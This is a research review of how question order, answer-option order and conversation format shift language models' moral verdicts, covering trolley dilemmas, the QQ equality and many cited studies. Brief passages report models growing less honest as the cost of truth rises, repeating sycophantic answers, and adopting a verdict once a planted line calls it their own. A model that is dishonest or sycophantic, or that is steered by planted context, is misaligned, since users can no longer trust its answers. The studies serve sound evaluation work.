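The equality failed in a poll about whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. With the questions in one order, 34% of people gave different answers for the two players, compared with 19% in the other order. Wang and Busemeyer explain that the interviewer gave background before each question, so the second answer depended on new information as well as on the first answer. Moral dilemmas also give a story before each question, so on this account Push and Switch could violate the equality just because their stories differ. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could count as part of each question, in which case the equality should hold. If that is right,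 the failure still needs an explanation.

### A simpler process with the same result

A respondent who sometimes just repeats an answer can also satisfy the equality, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves. In his symmetric repetition model, the respondent repeats the first answer with probability *r*, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come alone. Suppose that a model accepts Push with probability 0.3 alone and Switch with probability 0.8 alone, and that *r* is 0.25. Then:

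- Switch after Push: 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.675
- Push after Switch: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425

Each verdict moves 0.125 towards the other. The two verdicts can differ only when the model doesn't repeat itself, so they differ with probability 0.75 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.465 in either order. The QQ equality therefore holds exactly, without any quantum mathematics.

People don't usually show this symmetry, since their verdicts on Push hardly move. Kang also gives formulas for repetition that depends on the order or on the answer. With the same starting numbers, both of these versions come close to the human pattern:

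| What the model repeats, a quarter of the time | Switch after Push | Push after Switch | Verdicts differ, Push first | Verdicts differ, Switch first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any verdict | 0.675 | 0.425 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Only a verdict on Push | 0.675 | 0.300 | 0.465 | 0.620 |
| Only the verdict "wrong" | 0.660 | 0.285 | 0.480 | 0.605 |

The last two versions break the equality by similar amounts, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the equality alone. The researcher can tell them apart by looking at the runs in which the model accepts Push. In those runs, the model should then accept Switch 85% of the time if it repeats any verdict on Push, and 80% of the time if it repeats only "wrong".

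The "wrong"-only version fits the five-case series by Wiegmann and colleagues, where initial rejection persisted more than initial approval. But people can't just be repeating an answer they already gave, because reading Push without rating it has the same effect.

None of these versions allows contrast, which seems to be common in language models. In 15 of the 22 models that Armstrong tested, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half of the question pairs. Some of his pairs make this more likely, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby.

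### When a model is too certain

Kang tried the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed, and five were new judgments, such as whether each of two job candidates should get an interview. He calls his method a committed multi-turn protocol:

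1. Ask the first question and read the probabilities of the two possible answers.
2. Write one of those answers into the conversation as the model's own reply, and in a separate copy write the other.
3. Ask the second question in each copy and read the probabilities again.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of its first answer, then repeat everything with the questions in reverse order.

The method measures how the model answers next, even after a first answer that it would almost never give. For the survey pairs, Kang also swapped the "A" and "B" labels on the answers.

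By his criterion, which allows a difference of 0.02 between the two orders, 13 of the 18 pairs violated the equality. Swapping the letters changed the result for four of the 13 pairs that used letters. For Clinton and Gore, putting Clinton first lowered the probability of differing answers by 0.56 with one set of labels and raised it by 0.92 with the other. Among Gallup's respondents, that probability differed by 0.003 between the two orders.

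The model was also almost completely certain of its answers. Kang calls a pair saturated if the more likely answer has a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points where he measures it, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. He then told the model to answer as an average American respondent in the year of the original survey. This was possible for eight pairs, and seven of them were saturated.

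A researcher can still detect an order effect when a model's answers are saturated. If the model's noise floor is close to zero, a single flip is good evidence that the order made a difference, at least for that wording and those labels. It is harder to work out why the answer flipped. Suppose a model always rejects Push and always accepts Switch when it is presented alone, but always rejects Switch after Push. The model might be repeating whatever verdict it gave on Push, repeating that verdict only when it is "wrong", or rejecting Switch whenever Push is in the conversation. All three would produce the same answers because the model never accepts Push. Only runs in which it does accept Push could separate them. Kang's protocol can force such a run, but the result describes a conversation that the model would almost never have by itself.

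The QQ equality is also much less informative when every answer is certain, because the probability that the two answers differ is then either 0 or 1. If order reverses the verdict on only one dilemma, Switch or Push, that probability changes by 1 between the two orders, the largest violation possible. If order reverses both verdicts or neither, the equality holds exactly, so the test can show only whether exactly one verdict flipped.

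Kang tested one model and warns against generalising from it, but Armstrong's results suggest that saturation is widespread. Across 19 models trained to follow instructions, the answer to the second question, asked alone, had a probability of at least 0.99 in about two-thirds of his test pairs. Armstrong instead uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which still vary when a model is nearly certain. If the probability of acceptance falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6. Log-odds can therefore reveal an influence that changes almost no verdicts, but researchers can't compute them for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. The results can also change with the prompt. When Armstrong told Kang's model to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs in which the first answer pulled the second towards it rose from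 12% to 81%.

Experimenters could also choose dilemmas on which a model's verdicts are already split, but there may not be many. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to evenly divided on only ten of the 240 moral vignettes that Huang and Zhang used. When a user said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict, the flip rate rose by 92 percentage points on those ten and by 26 points across the whole set. An order effect measured only on dilemmas like these would probably overstate how much order matters in general.

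## Does the order of the answer options change a model's moral verdict?

Many models change their moral verdict when only the order of the answer options changes, and one early model reversed its answer almost every time. This option-order effect is the easiest order effect to test because reversing the options leaves the dilemma unchanged. Its size and direction vary too much with the model, the labels and the question for a single figure to describe it.

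### Early results with reversed options

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 psychology studies on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In one study, participants say whether they are liberal or conservative and then rate how much different concerns matter for moral judgment. GPT-3.5's answer to the political question was "conservative" in 99.6% of runs, but "liberal" in 99.3% when the order of the options was reversed. Its ratings of moral concerns leaned right under both orders.

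Here, the thousand identical answers mostly reflected the order of the options rather than a firm conviction. Six of the 14 studies, including one with trolley cases, produced almost no variation between runs. Most of these fixed answers, however, stayed the same when Park and colleagues changed the order of the options.

Option order also undermined some published conclusions about models' moral preferences. The Moral Machine is an experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto put similar scenarios to several models and reported that most of them, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the test with 50,000 scenarios on Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta, and got almost the same results. About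 80% of the answers were usable, and 53% of those were "Case 1".

When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. Its apparent preferences on nine dimensions, such as age, sex and social status, almost entirely reversed. Swapping the two original labels also changed the preferences substantially.

A model that only favours one answer letter can appear to favour the young. Oh and Demberg traced this problem to the scenarios, which did not distribute the characters evenly between the two options. Suppose the second option spares the younger group in 60% of scenarios. A model that always picks the second option will then seem to prefer the young by 20 percentage points, and a model that always picks the first will seem to prefer the old by the same amount. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios,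 some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions and seemed to choose at random. Small changes to the prompt could still change the preferences of every model they tested.

### The bias towards "no"

A larger dispute concerns yes-or-no questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. In their first study, with 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The second study, with 490 people, also varied the phrasing of the question. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing meant that "no" endorsed the opposite course. People showed no such tendency. A model with this bias might say "no" both when asked whether to divert the trolley and when asked whether to leave it on its course.

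The finding is hard to interpret because a model that favors "no" in reply to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" could be favoring rejection, the word "no" itself, or the last option listed.

Tests of omission bias, the tendency to prefer inaction whatever its results, can have a similar problem. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of scenarios for *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" both times counts as biased towards omission, because it lets the deer live in one version and die in the other. The rate of this bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, both from Google. But "no" always means inaction in these pairs, so a model that just favours the word would get the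 same score as one that is reluctant to intervene.

### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, by Haonan Huang, separates the three by varying each one while balancing the others. It covers ten models available in mid-2026, most of them with several reasoning settings, and its main comparisons use 18 dilemmas. With Push as an example, the method works like this:

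1. Ask "Do you approve of pushing the man? Answer only with yes or no." In a new session, ask the same question with "oppose" in place of "approve". A model that endorses the push should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.
2. Take the probability that the model endorses the push when the question says "approve", and subtract the probability that it does so when the question says "oppose". The result, *d*, is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for one that always says "no" and +1 for one that always says "yes".
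3. Ask both questions again with "no or yes" at the end. This gives two values, *d*(yes first) and *d*(no first).
4. Split the bias into two parts:
   - pull of the word = ½[*d*(yes first) + *d*(no first)]
   - pull of the position = ½[*d*(yes first) − *d*(no first)]
5. The word "no" is still also a rejection, so replace the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". Run all eight combinations of verb, letter assignment and printed order, and measure how far the model favours the affirmative answer overall. The model's view of the push cancels out, as do its preferences for a letter or a position. What remains is a preference for affirming or rejecting as such, which Haonan Huang calls verdict attachment.

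Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had the largest bias. Its *d* was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first, which gives a pull of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the last position. It answered "no" to almost everything but had no measurable preference for rejecting things, since its verdict attachment was +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar; those two pulls were −0.40 and −0.33.

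Cheung and colleagues had reworded the whole question, though, rather than swapping one verb. Haonan Huang therefore gave three models, all running without reasoning, question pairs taken from their study or modelled on it, with the answer options in both orders. The scores below are the share of pairs that got two "no" answers minus the share that got two "yes" answers.

| Model | "yes or no" | "no or yes" | Both orders combined |
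|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The bias that Cheung and colleagues reported therefore persists in these models when the order of the options is balanced. But using only "yes or no" would have made Haiku and Sonnet look equally biased, even though Haiku's bias falls by about three-quarters when "no" comes first.

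The bias towards "no" is much weaker in some other models, and reasoning often reduces it. On the approve and oppose questions with "yes" printed first, *d* shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, and from −0.32 to −0.04 for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 had almost no bias even without reasoning, while GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards "yes" at low and high reasoning settings.

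A model can be biased even when its *d* is near zero. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a *d* of only −0.08, but with letters in place of words its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any model. That result depended on the wording. When Haonan Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping the verb, Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13, which could be chance, and the model clearly favoured the word "no" instead.

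A model's position bias can also change with the answer labels. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the last option when the answers were "yes" and "no", favoured the first when they were plus and minus signs, and had almost no preference when they were "A" and "B". A correction estimated with one set of labels could therefore make the results worse with another.

### Trolley cases with the options reversed

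*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) reports the most direct test on Switch and Push. Himmelreich was checking a claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that a reasoning model from OpenAI gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often accepted one death to prevent several. Their prompt named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested a "Yes or No" answer. Himmelreich ran this prompt on four OpenAI models, along with one variant that reversed the options and another that described the dilemma in full. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers in 100 runs. The models whose names begin with "o3" are reasoning models.

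| Dilemma | Model | "Yes or No" | "No or Yes" | Described in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 |
| Switch | GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Switch | o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch | o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Push | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push | GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Push | o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 |
| Push | o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 |

Reversing the options never changed the share of "Yes" answers by more than 12 points. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects. GPT-4o's approval of Switch rose from 14% to 100% when the prompt included a description of the case, and to 99% when the question was whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". The "morally permissible" wording also raised GPT-4o mini's approval of Push from 7% to 92%, but this is arguably a different question, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

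The reversal had its largest effect on refusals, which the "Yes" column doesn't show. On Push, o3 refused to answer in 55% of runs with "Yes or No" and in 28% with "No or Yes", while its "No" answers rose from 40% to 66%. For o3-mini, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and "No" answers rose from 12% to 46%. Discarding refusals would make o3-mini's approval appear to fall from 14% to 4% of the remaining answers, although the model said "Yes" equally often in both conditions.

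GPT-4o mini answered "Yes" to Switch in all 100 runs of the original prompt, but Himmelreich found that it also answered "Yes" when the prompt reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Its unanimous answers to the original prompt are therefore poor evidence that it approves of pulling the lever.

Results from commercial models can also change over time. GPT-4o answered "Yes" to the original Switch prompt in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later. Reversing the options never changed the share of "Yes" answers by that much. Option-order effects may change over time too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option roughly halved between June and August 2026, although the model's name had not changed. That estimate is based on only 11 matched groups of questions.

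### Does the model have a view at all?

Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama 2 cannot reason morally about Moral Machine scenarios. That conclusion is fair for a model that picks (B) almost regardless of what (B) contains. It doesn't apply to every model with an option-order effect, because the dilemma and the layout can both influence an answer.

Haonan Huang tested this by measuring the models' views in two ways that didn't use yes/no questions. First, the models rated how acceptable each course of action was, on scales that varied in length, direction and wording. Second, they stated in their own words what they would do, and two separate models classified the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. For a typical model setting, the correlation between the two measures across dilemmas was 0.87. It was 0.84 even for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the model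 that had said "no" to almost everything. This is good evidence that the model distinguished between the dilemmas and that the yes/no format hid those distinctions.

Option order should matter most where a model has no strong view. Haonan Huang describes this with a simple formula. Let *θ* be the model's view of an action, from −1 (reject) to +1 (endorse), *m* the strength of the pull towards a word or position, and *s* a number that is smaller for more decisive models. The probability of endorsing the action is

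1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*))

with a plus sign when the favoured word or position stands for endorsement, and a minus sign when it stands for rejection. Take *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2. If the model is undecided (*θ* = 0), the probability of endorsement is 73% in one format and 27% in the other. If it strongly favours the action (*θ* = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The same pull produces a gap of 46 points on the first dilemma and 4 on the second.

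Oh and Demberg's results are consistent with this, since accuracy stayed high across versions of the prompt when the scenarios contained no real dilemma. The formula also explains why a small effect doesn't prove that a model is robust. Gemini 3 Flash showed little bias, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was little affected by the words or their positions even though 17 of the 18 were close calls, which is much better evidence of robustness.

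Option order can distort comparisons between models and people even when both answer the same questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions and response format as its human participants for its main analysis. If a model favors the last option and people don't, part of the measured difference in moral judgment will come from the order of the options. Oh and Demberg also cite work by Tjuatja and colleagues in which typos changed models' survey answers, though people are known to ignore them.

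People asking a chatbot for advice seldom restrict it to yes or no, so free-text answers are closer to ordinary use. Option order matters more when software needs a one-word verdict, for example to block a request or to grade another model's answer. Asking in both orders will reveal the close cases, but someone still has to decide how to handle those where the verdicts disagree.

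## Does judging one dilemma change a model's verdict on the next?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a language model Switch and Push, or any other matched pair of moral dilemmas, in both orders within one conversation. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?*, it is still unsettled whether order and wording effects are larger in models than in people.

Related experiments suggest that an earlier case changes later verdicts in many models. They give little reason to expect the human pattern, in which people approve of Switch less after judging Push, but their approval of Push hardly changes after judging Switch. In some experiments, the later answer moves away from the earlier one.

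### Pairs of judgments in both orders

Five of Kang's 18 question pairs, which were new judgments rather than survey items, come closest to the missing experiment. In one, his small Qwen model decides whether to interview each of two equally qualified applicants for the same software job. Candidate K has a two-year gap in employment, and Candidate L has changed jobs five times in six years.

Asking about K first lowered the probability of a "yes" for L by 56 percentage points, while asking about L first made no difference to K. In four of the five pairs, order moved one verdict by at least 49 points and the other by less than five. People show a similar imbalance between Switch and Push. But Kang's figures imply that in all four pairs, the model's two answers differed more often when the question that order affected more came second. For example, putting K first made the model 56 points more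 likely to approve K and reject L. This looks like contrast, whereas people show assimilation.

The job candidates are a poor substitute for trolley cases because K and L are competing. A "yes" to K might be a reason to be stricter with L, even though the question doesn't limit the number of interviews. Kang also tested these five pairs with only one set of answer labels, and swapping labels had changed several of his survey results.

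Armstrong tested far more models, though not on moral dilemmas. Changing the planted first answer from "No" to "Yes" shifted the probability of a second "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of his 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, which was very small. The shifts were 6 and 12 points in the two largest models, which each have over 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't remove the effect.

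Training seems to affect which way the first verdict shifts the second. Armstrong tested three models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Before it, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 63%, 74% and 93% of question pairs. Afterwards, the figures were 44%, 52% and 48%. Three models is a small sample, but the drop suggests that models that only continue text tend to repeat their previous answer, and that chat models, the kind people ask for moral advice, do so less.

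### Earlier deeds and earlier refusals

The experiments in *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) are closer to moral judgment. A model reads about someone's good or bad past conduct, followed by a choice that is the same in either case. The moral choice was generally more likely after a good history than after a bad one, which is assimilation. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points across eight models and was statistically significant in five.

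Attributing the same history to a different person weakened the effect in four models, but that person's deeds still shifted choices in three. So in some models it mattered who had done the deeds, and the moral tone of the text mattered too. Good and bad histories differ in content, so this is a context effect and is not evidence about order.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested a Llama 3.1 model on the same question while varying what the model had done in the previous turn. The model tended to repeat refusals and sycophantic answers much more than hallucinations (made-up facts).

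Refusals could mislead anyone who tests Switch after Push. With Himmelreich's original prompt, for example, o3-mini usually refused to answer Push but always approved of Switch. If a refusal on Push makes a refusal on Switch more likely, the approval rate for Switch over all runs will fall even if the model never judges Switch to be wrong.

### What the "Bayesian hypocrisy" study put in order

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, report large order effects in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Most of these effects concern estimates of probability. The researchers adapted tasks that Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. In the first, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model makes three kinds of estimate:

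- the prior, which is the chance that the man is the doctor
- the posterior, which is the same chance once the model learns that the man, or in other runs the woman, recently performed surgery
- the likelihoods, which are the percentages of doctors and of nurses who perform surgery

Bayes' rule connects them. If the man performed the surgery, the odds that he is the doctor are the prior odds multiplied by

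(share of doctors who perform surgery) / (share of nurses who perform surgery)

The prior always came before the posterior. What varied was whether the model gave the likelihoods before both or after both.

Giving the likelihoods first changed the posteriors. Vitali and Banaji measured the effect with a rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when neither group of answers tends to be higher and 1 when every answer in one group exceeds every answer in the other. It was 0.74 for Claude and 0.54 for GPT-4o. People showed a weaker effect, at 0.33. In a second study, about a pilot and a flight attendant, order again changed the models' estimates but not people's.

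The correlation of 0.74 reflects a shift of only about five points. Claude gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 sessions with the likelihoods first, and its median was 95% with the likelihoods last. The correlation was high because Claude's answers varied so little. The shift is also not clearly a mistake. The models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero, which implies that whoever operated is the doctor. Asking for that share first put the premise into the conversation, and Claude's posterior was then consistent with it. Judging Push first does not introduce a comparable premise about Switch.

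In the moral judgment task, a "Person X" says that a man who has performed surgery is more likely to be a doctor than a woman who has. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. In a pilot study that replaced the doctor with a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, the models' ratings depended on whether the man or the woman came first, but people's ratings did not. This order effect on a moral judgment comes from the order of two people within a case, rather than the order of the cases.

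When one session included both tasks, the model always made its own estimates before it judged Person X. Vitali and Banaji call the result hypocrisy because the models condemned Person X for the kind of inference they had just made themselves. Vitali and Banaji never reversed the two tasks, but in an earlier pilot the models judged Person X without making any estimates first. In both the pilot and the later experiment, Claude almost always gave the lowest rating and GPT-4o's median rating was 2. The ratings had plenty of room to rise if making the inference first had made the models more lenient towards it.

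Working through the inference may make people more tolerant of it, though it did not have this effect on the models. People's median rating of Person X was 1.75 when they had made no estimates, and between 3 and 4 on each of the four scales when they had. These ratings came from separate samples in separate studies, so the gap may have other causes.

### Being told what it said before

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether a model sticks to a verdict because it is told the verdict is its own. Eight models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). In the second study, they found each model's most likely answer to a dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a line attributing one of the other six answers to the model, such as "Note that your previous answer was" followed by a number. Other versions attributed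 the answer to the user or to another AI.

Wang and Koch count a model as committed if the planted answer becomes more probable than its original favourite. Three models were very susceptible:

| Model | Planted as its own answer | Planted as the user's | Planted as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

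In the other five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an answer planted as the model's own succeeded in only 12% to 42% of trials. In all five, it still succeeded 5 to 27 percentage points more often than the same answer attributed to another AI, so the number itself can't explain these gaps.

Much of the effect depends on the word "your". On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o committed in 81% of trials when the line contained both "Note that" and "your", 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version hardly responded to either.

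This is good evidence that attributing an answer to the model makes that answer more likely, at least on the same dilemma. It doesn't show that a verdict on Push would affect a verdict on Switch, because a model could repeat its supposed answer to one dilemma and still judge a new one independently. The planted line also only reported an earlier answer, whereas in an ordinary conversation the answer itself appears in the model's own turn.

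Wang and Koch also claim that a model sticks with a planted answer once it has committed to it. They presented the dilemma once more, with an argument for the model's original answer. Seven of the models gave the planted answer again in 26% to 47% of the committed trials, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. But this was a separate request that repeated the planted line and contained no record that the model had adopted the answer. The results therefore show that the line can outweigh a counterargument on some dilemmas, but not that committing to an answer made a model more likely to stick with it.

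### One choice or a series

Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) report in *TPvG* that repeating a moral choice can change it. TPvG, short for "Text-based Pain-versus-Gain", adapts an experiment in which people could keep money or spend it to reduce electric shocks to someone else. Eleven models made the choice either once, in a short or more detailed version, or over a series of trials.

The models kept an average of £0.36 and £0.55 in the one-shot versions, and £7.28 in the basic series. Nine of the eleven models kept more in the series than in the short one-shot version, and the other two kept nothing in any version. The average fell to £4.86 in a final version, which also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock.

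This could be carryover. A model that keeps a little money on the first trial might repeat that choice until the total is large. But the question also changed, from "What would you choose to do?" to "How much do you choose to spend this trial?", which makes a partial amount a more natural answer. The one-shot choice seems to have been all or nothing in practice. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model that kept anything in those versions, the published averages and standard deviations exactly match ten runs in which it kept £20 in two or three and nothing in the rest. Qwen2.5-14B kept exactly £10 in every run of the basic series, which would fit an even split on each trial, with no influence from one trial to the next.

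Zhang and colleagues could distinguish between these possibilities by asking each per-trial question in a new session. If the models still kept about £7 in total, the wording would explain the result. Reversing the order of the trials would not help, because every trial in the basic series poses the same choice.

### Dilemmas that escalate

For *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 3,302 moral dilemmas, each with five steps of increasing difficulty. In their example, someone short of money finds a wallet full of cash. A stranger then demands it, a distressed person claims to need it for a child's medical treatment, that person turns violent, and finally a police officer orders the finder to hand it over. Nine models chose between two actions at each step, with the earlier steps and their own previous choices in the prompt.

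The models' choices changed across the steps. Wu and colleagues labelled each action with a moral value, such as care or fairness, and scored how often a model chose each value, from −0.5 (never) to +0.5 (always). Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness rose from 0.026 at the first step to 0.182 at the fifth. But the facts of the dilemma also changed at each step, so a model that judged every step in isolation could produce the same rise.

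The researchers gave models each step alone, each step with its history, or all five steps at once. They write that the models made short-sighted choices centred on care when they saw each step alone, adapted while staying coherent when they also saw the history, and became rigid when they saw all the steps at once. But they give no figures for these differences, so we cannot tell how much of the change comes from earlier steps.

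Reversing the steps wouldn't work because the story makes sense in only one order. The story also doesn't always follow the model's choices. A model that chooses to keep the cash at the first step later receives a text in which "you" have set out to find the owner. If its answers then change, the change may simply reflect what the story says "you" did.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes of each dilemma but presented every version in a separate prompt. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models tended to become less honest as the cost rose. No earlier answer could have caused this, so higher stakes are enough to change a model's choices.

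The same dilemma could be used to separate the effect of escalation from the effect of order. A researcher could present the amounts from lowest to highest in one conversation, from highest to lowest in another, and each amount alone in a separate session. If the model is equally honest at $20,000 in all three conditions, only the cost matters. If it is more honest at $20,000 when the amounts rise than when they fall, it is probably staying consistent with its earlier answers. Wiegmann and colleagues' five trolley cases allow the same comparison.

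### The missing experiment

The four basic conditions, with each case alone and the pair in both orders, would show whether there is an order effect and which verdict moves. Working out why requires a few more conditions, in which something else precedes Switch:

1. Push without a question, followed by a neutral reply such as "Understood"
2. Push with a planted verdict of "permissible"
3. an unrelated act, such as reading a friend's diary, with a planted verdict of "wrong"
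4. a neutral story about as long as Push

Each explanation then predicts a different set of results. The table assumes that a model left to itself calls Push wrong and Switch permissible.

| Explanation | Switch after Push judged "wrong" | Switch after Push without a verdict | Switch after Push judged "permissible" | Switch after an unrelated "wrong" | Push after Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
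| The model repeats its last answer | Falls | No change | No change or rises | Falls | Rises |
| The model keeps its verdicts on killing consistent | Falls | No change | No change or rises | No change | Rises |
| Push draws attention to the death in Switch | Falls | Falls | Falls | No change | No change |
| Switch looks mild beside Push | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change | Falls |

Only the third explanation predicts the full human pattern, including the fall in approval of Switch when people read Push without judging it. A model that reasons before it answers might judge Push in its reasoning, which could make the second column harder to interpret.

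The neutral story is a control, because any extra text may unsettle a weak verdict. Yuan and colleagues found that rewording a dilemma, or running it again unchanged, reversed dishonest answers much more often than honest ones. If verdicts on Switch are similarly fragile, they could fall after Push while verdicts on Push do not change, even if nothing specific to Push caused the drop. In that case, verdicts on Switch should also fall after the neutral story. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) similarly places morally irrelevant text before dilemmas.

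Whether the experiment detects an order effect could depend on the answer scale. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), all five frontier models called diverting the trolley permissible, so models might answer a yes-or-no question the same way in every condition. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a confidence of only 3 out of 5, which suggests that a permissibility rating could still fall. The six-point scale from the human experiments would allow for such a drop and make the results easier to compare with the human data.

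Himmelreich warns that a prompt beginning "You know the Trolley Problem" may trigger an answer learned in training, so prompts should describe each case in full without naming it. Even then, a model will probably recognise a famous case like the runaway trolley. Wiegmann and Waldmann's stories about a fire, a shark and a gas leak are less familiar, and they produced the same one-sided effect in people.

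The experiment would be cheap. Lanteri and colleagues found a 16-point drop in people, and measuring a drop of that size with a 95% margin of error of 8 points would take about 140 runs per order. More runs would only make the estimate for that one pair of dilemmas more precise, so the money is better spent on testing dozens of pairs and several models, including some that reason before answering.

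## Do answers differ when a questionnaire is given in one conversation or in separate ones?

Answers often differ, sometimes by enough to change a study's conclusions. A moral questionnaire has the same problem as the Push and Switch dilemmas, but with dozens of items instead of two.

### Three ways to ask

A researcher can give a model a questionnaire in any of these formats:

| Format | What the model can read when it answers an item | Nearest human equivalent |
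|---|---|---|
| All items in one prompt | Every item, including later ones, and the answers it has written so far | A paper form that the respondent can read through before starting |
| Items in turn, with the history kept | The earlier items and its own answers to them | An interview, or an online survey with one question per page |
| Each item in a new session | Only that item | A different person for every question |

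Research on language models commonly asks each question in a separate session, which has no exact human equivalent because nobody can make a person forget the previous question. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025) describe one disconnected prompt per question as the approach in the literature they follow. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also gives each of 242 survey items its own prompt, but places every item in 625 background situations.

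Separate sessions can reveal inconsistencies that a shared conversation might hide, because a model might repeat its first answer when related questions follow one another. Schelb and colleagues asked 15 models, in separate sessions, whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, whether they would divert it, and what they would do in an equivalent story about a plane crash. Qwen 2.5 72B always approved of diverting the trolley and always chose to divert it, but chose the equivalent action in the plane story only 46% of the time. By the researchers' count, only two models were consistent across all three versions.

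### Kidney patients, together and apart

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, by Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce, provides the most detailed comparison of formats on moral questions. In its scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily.

One set has eight scenarios, which vary the behaviour and whether Patient B stopped after the diagnosis. Models rate how responsible Patient B is for the behaviour, the disease and missing out on the transplant. The other set has 18 scenarios, which also vary what Patient B could have known about the risks. Here models choose whether the kidney should go to Patient A, Patient B or one of them at random, and then rate four statements about fairness, responsibility and fault.

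In the main experiment, each conversation represented one human participant. The model worked through a whole set of scenarios, keeping the conversation history, and received all the questions about each scenario together. The researchers then repeated the experiment, asking each question in a separate prompt with only its scenario. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

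The difference between the two formats was statistically significant in 72% of 130 comparisons, each covering one configuration's ratings on one question. The average absolute difference was 0.44 points on the five-point scale used for the first set and 0.56 points on the seven-point scale used for the second. Models chose random allocation in 83% of trials in the shared conversations and in 64% when asked the question alone.

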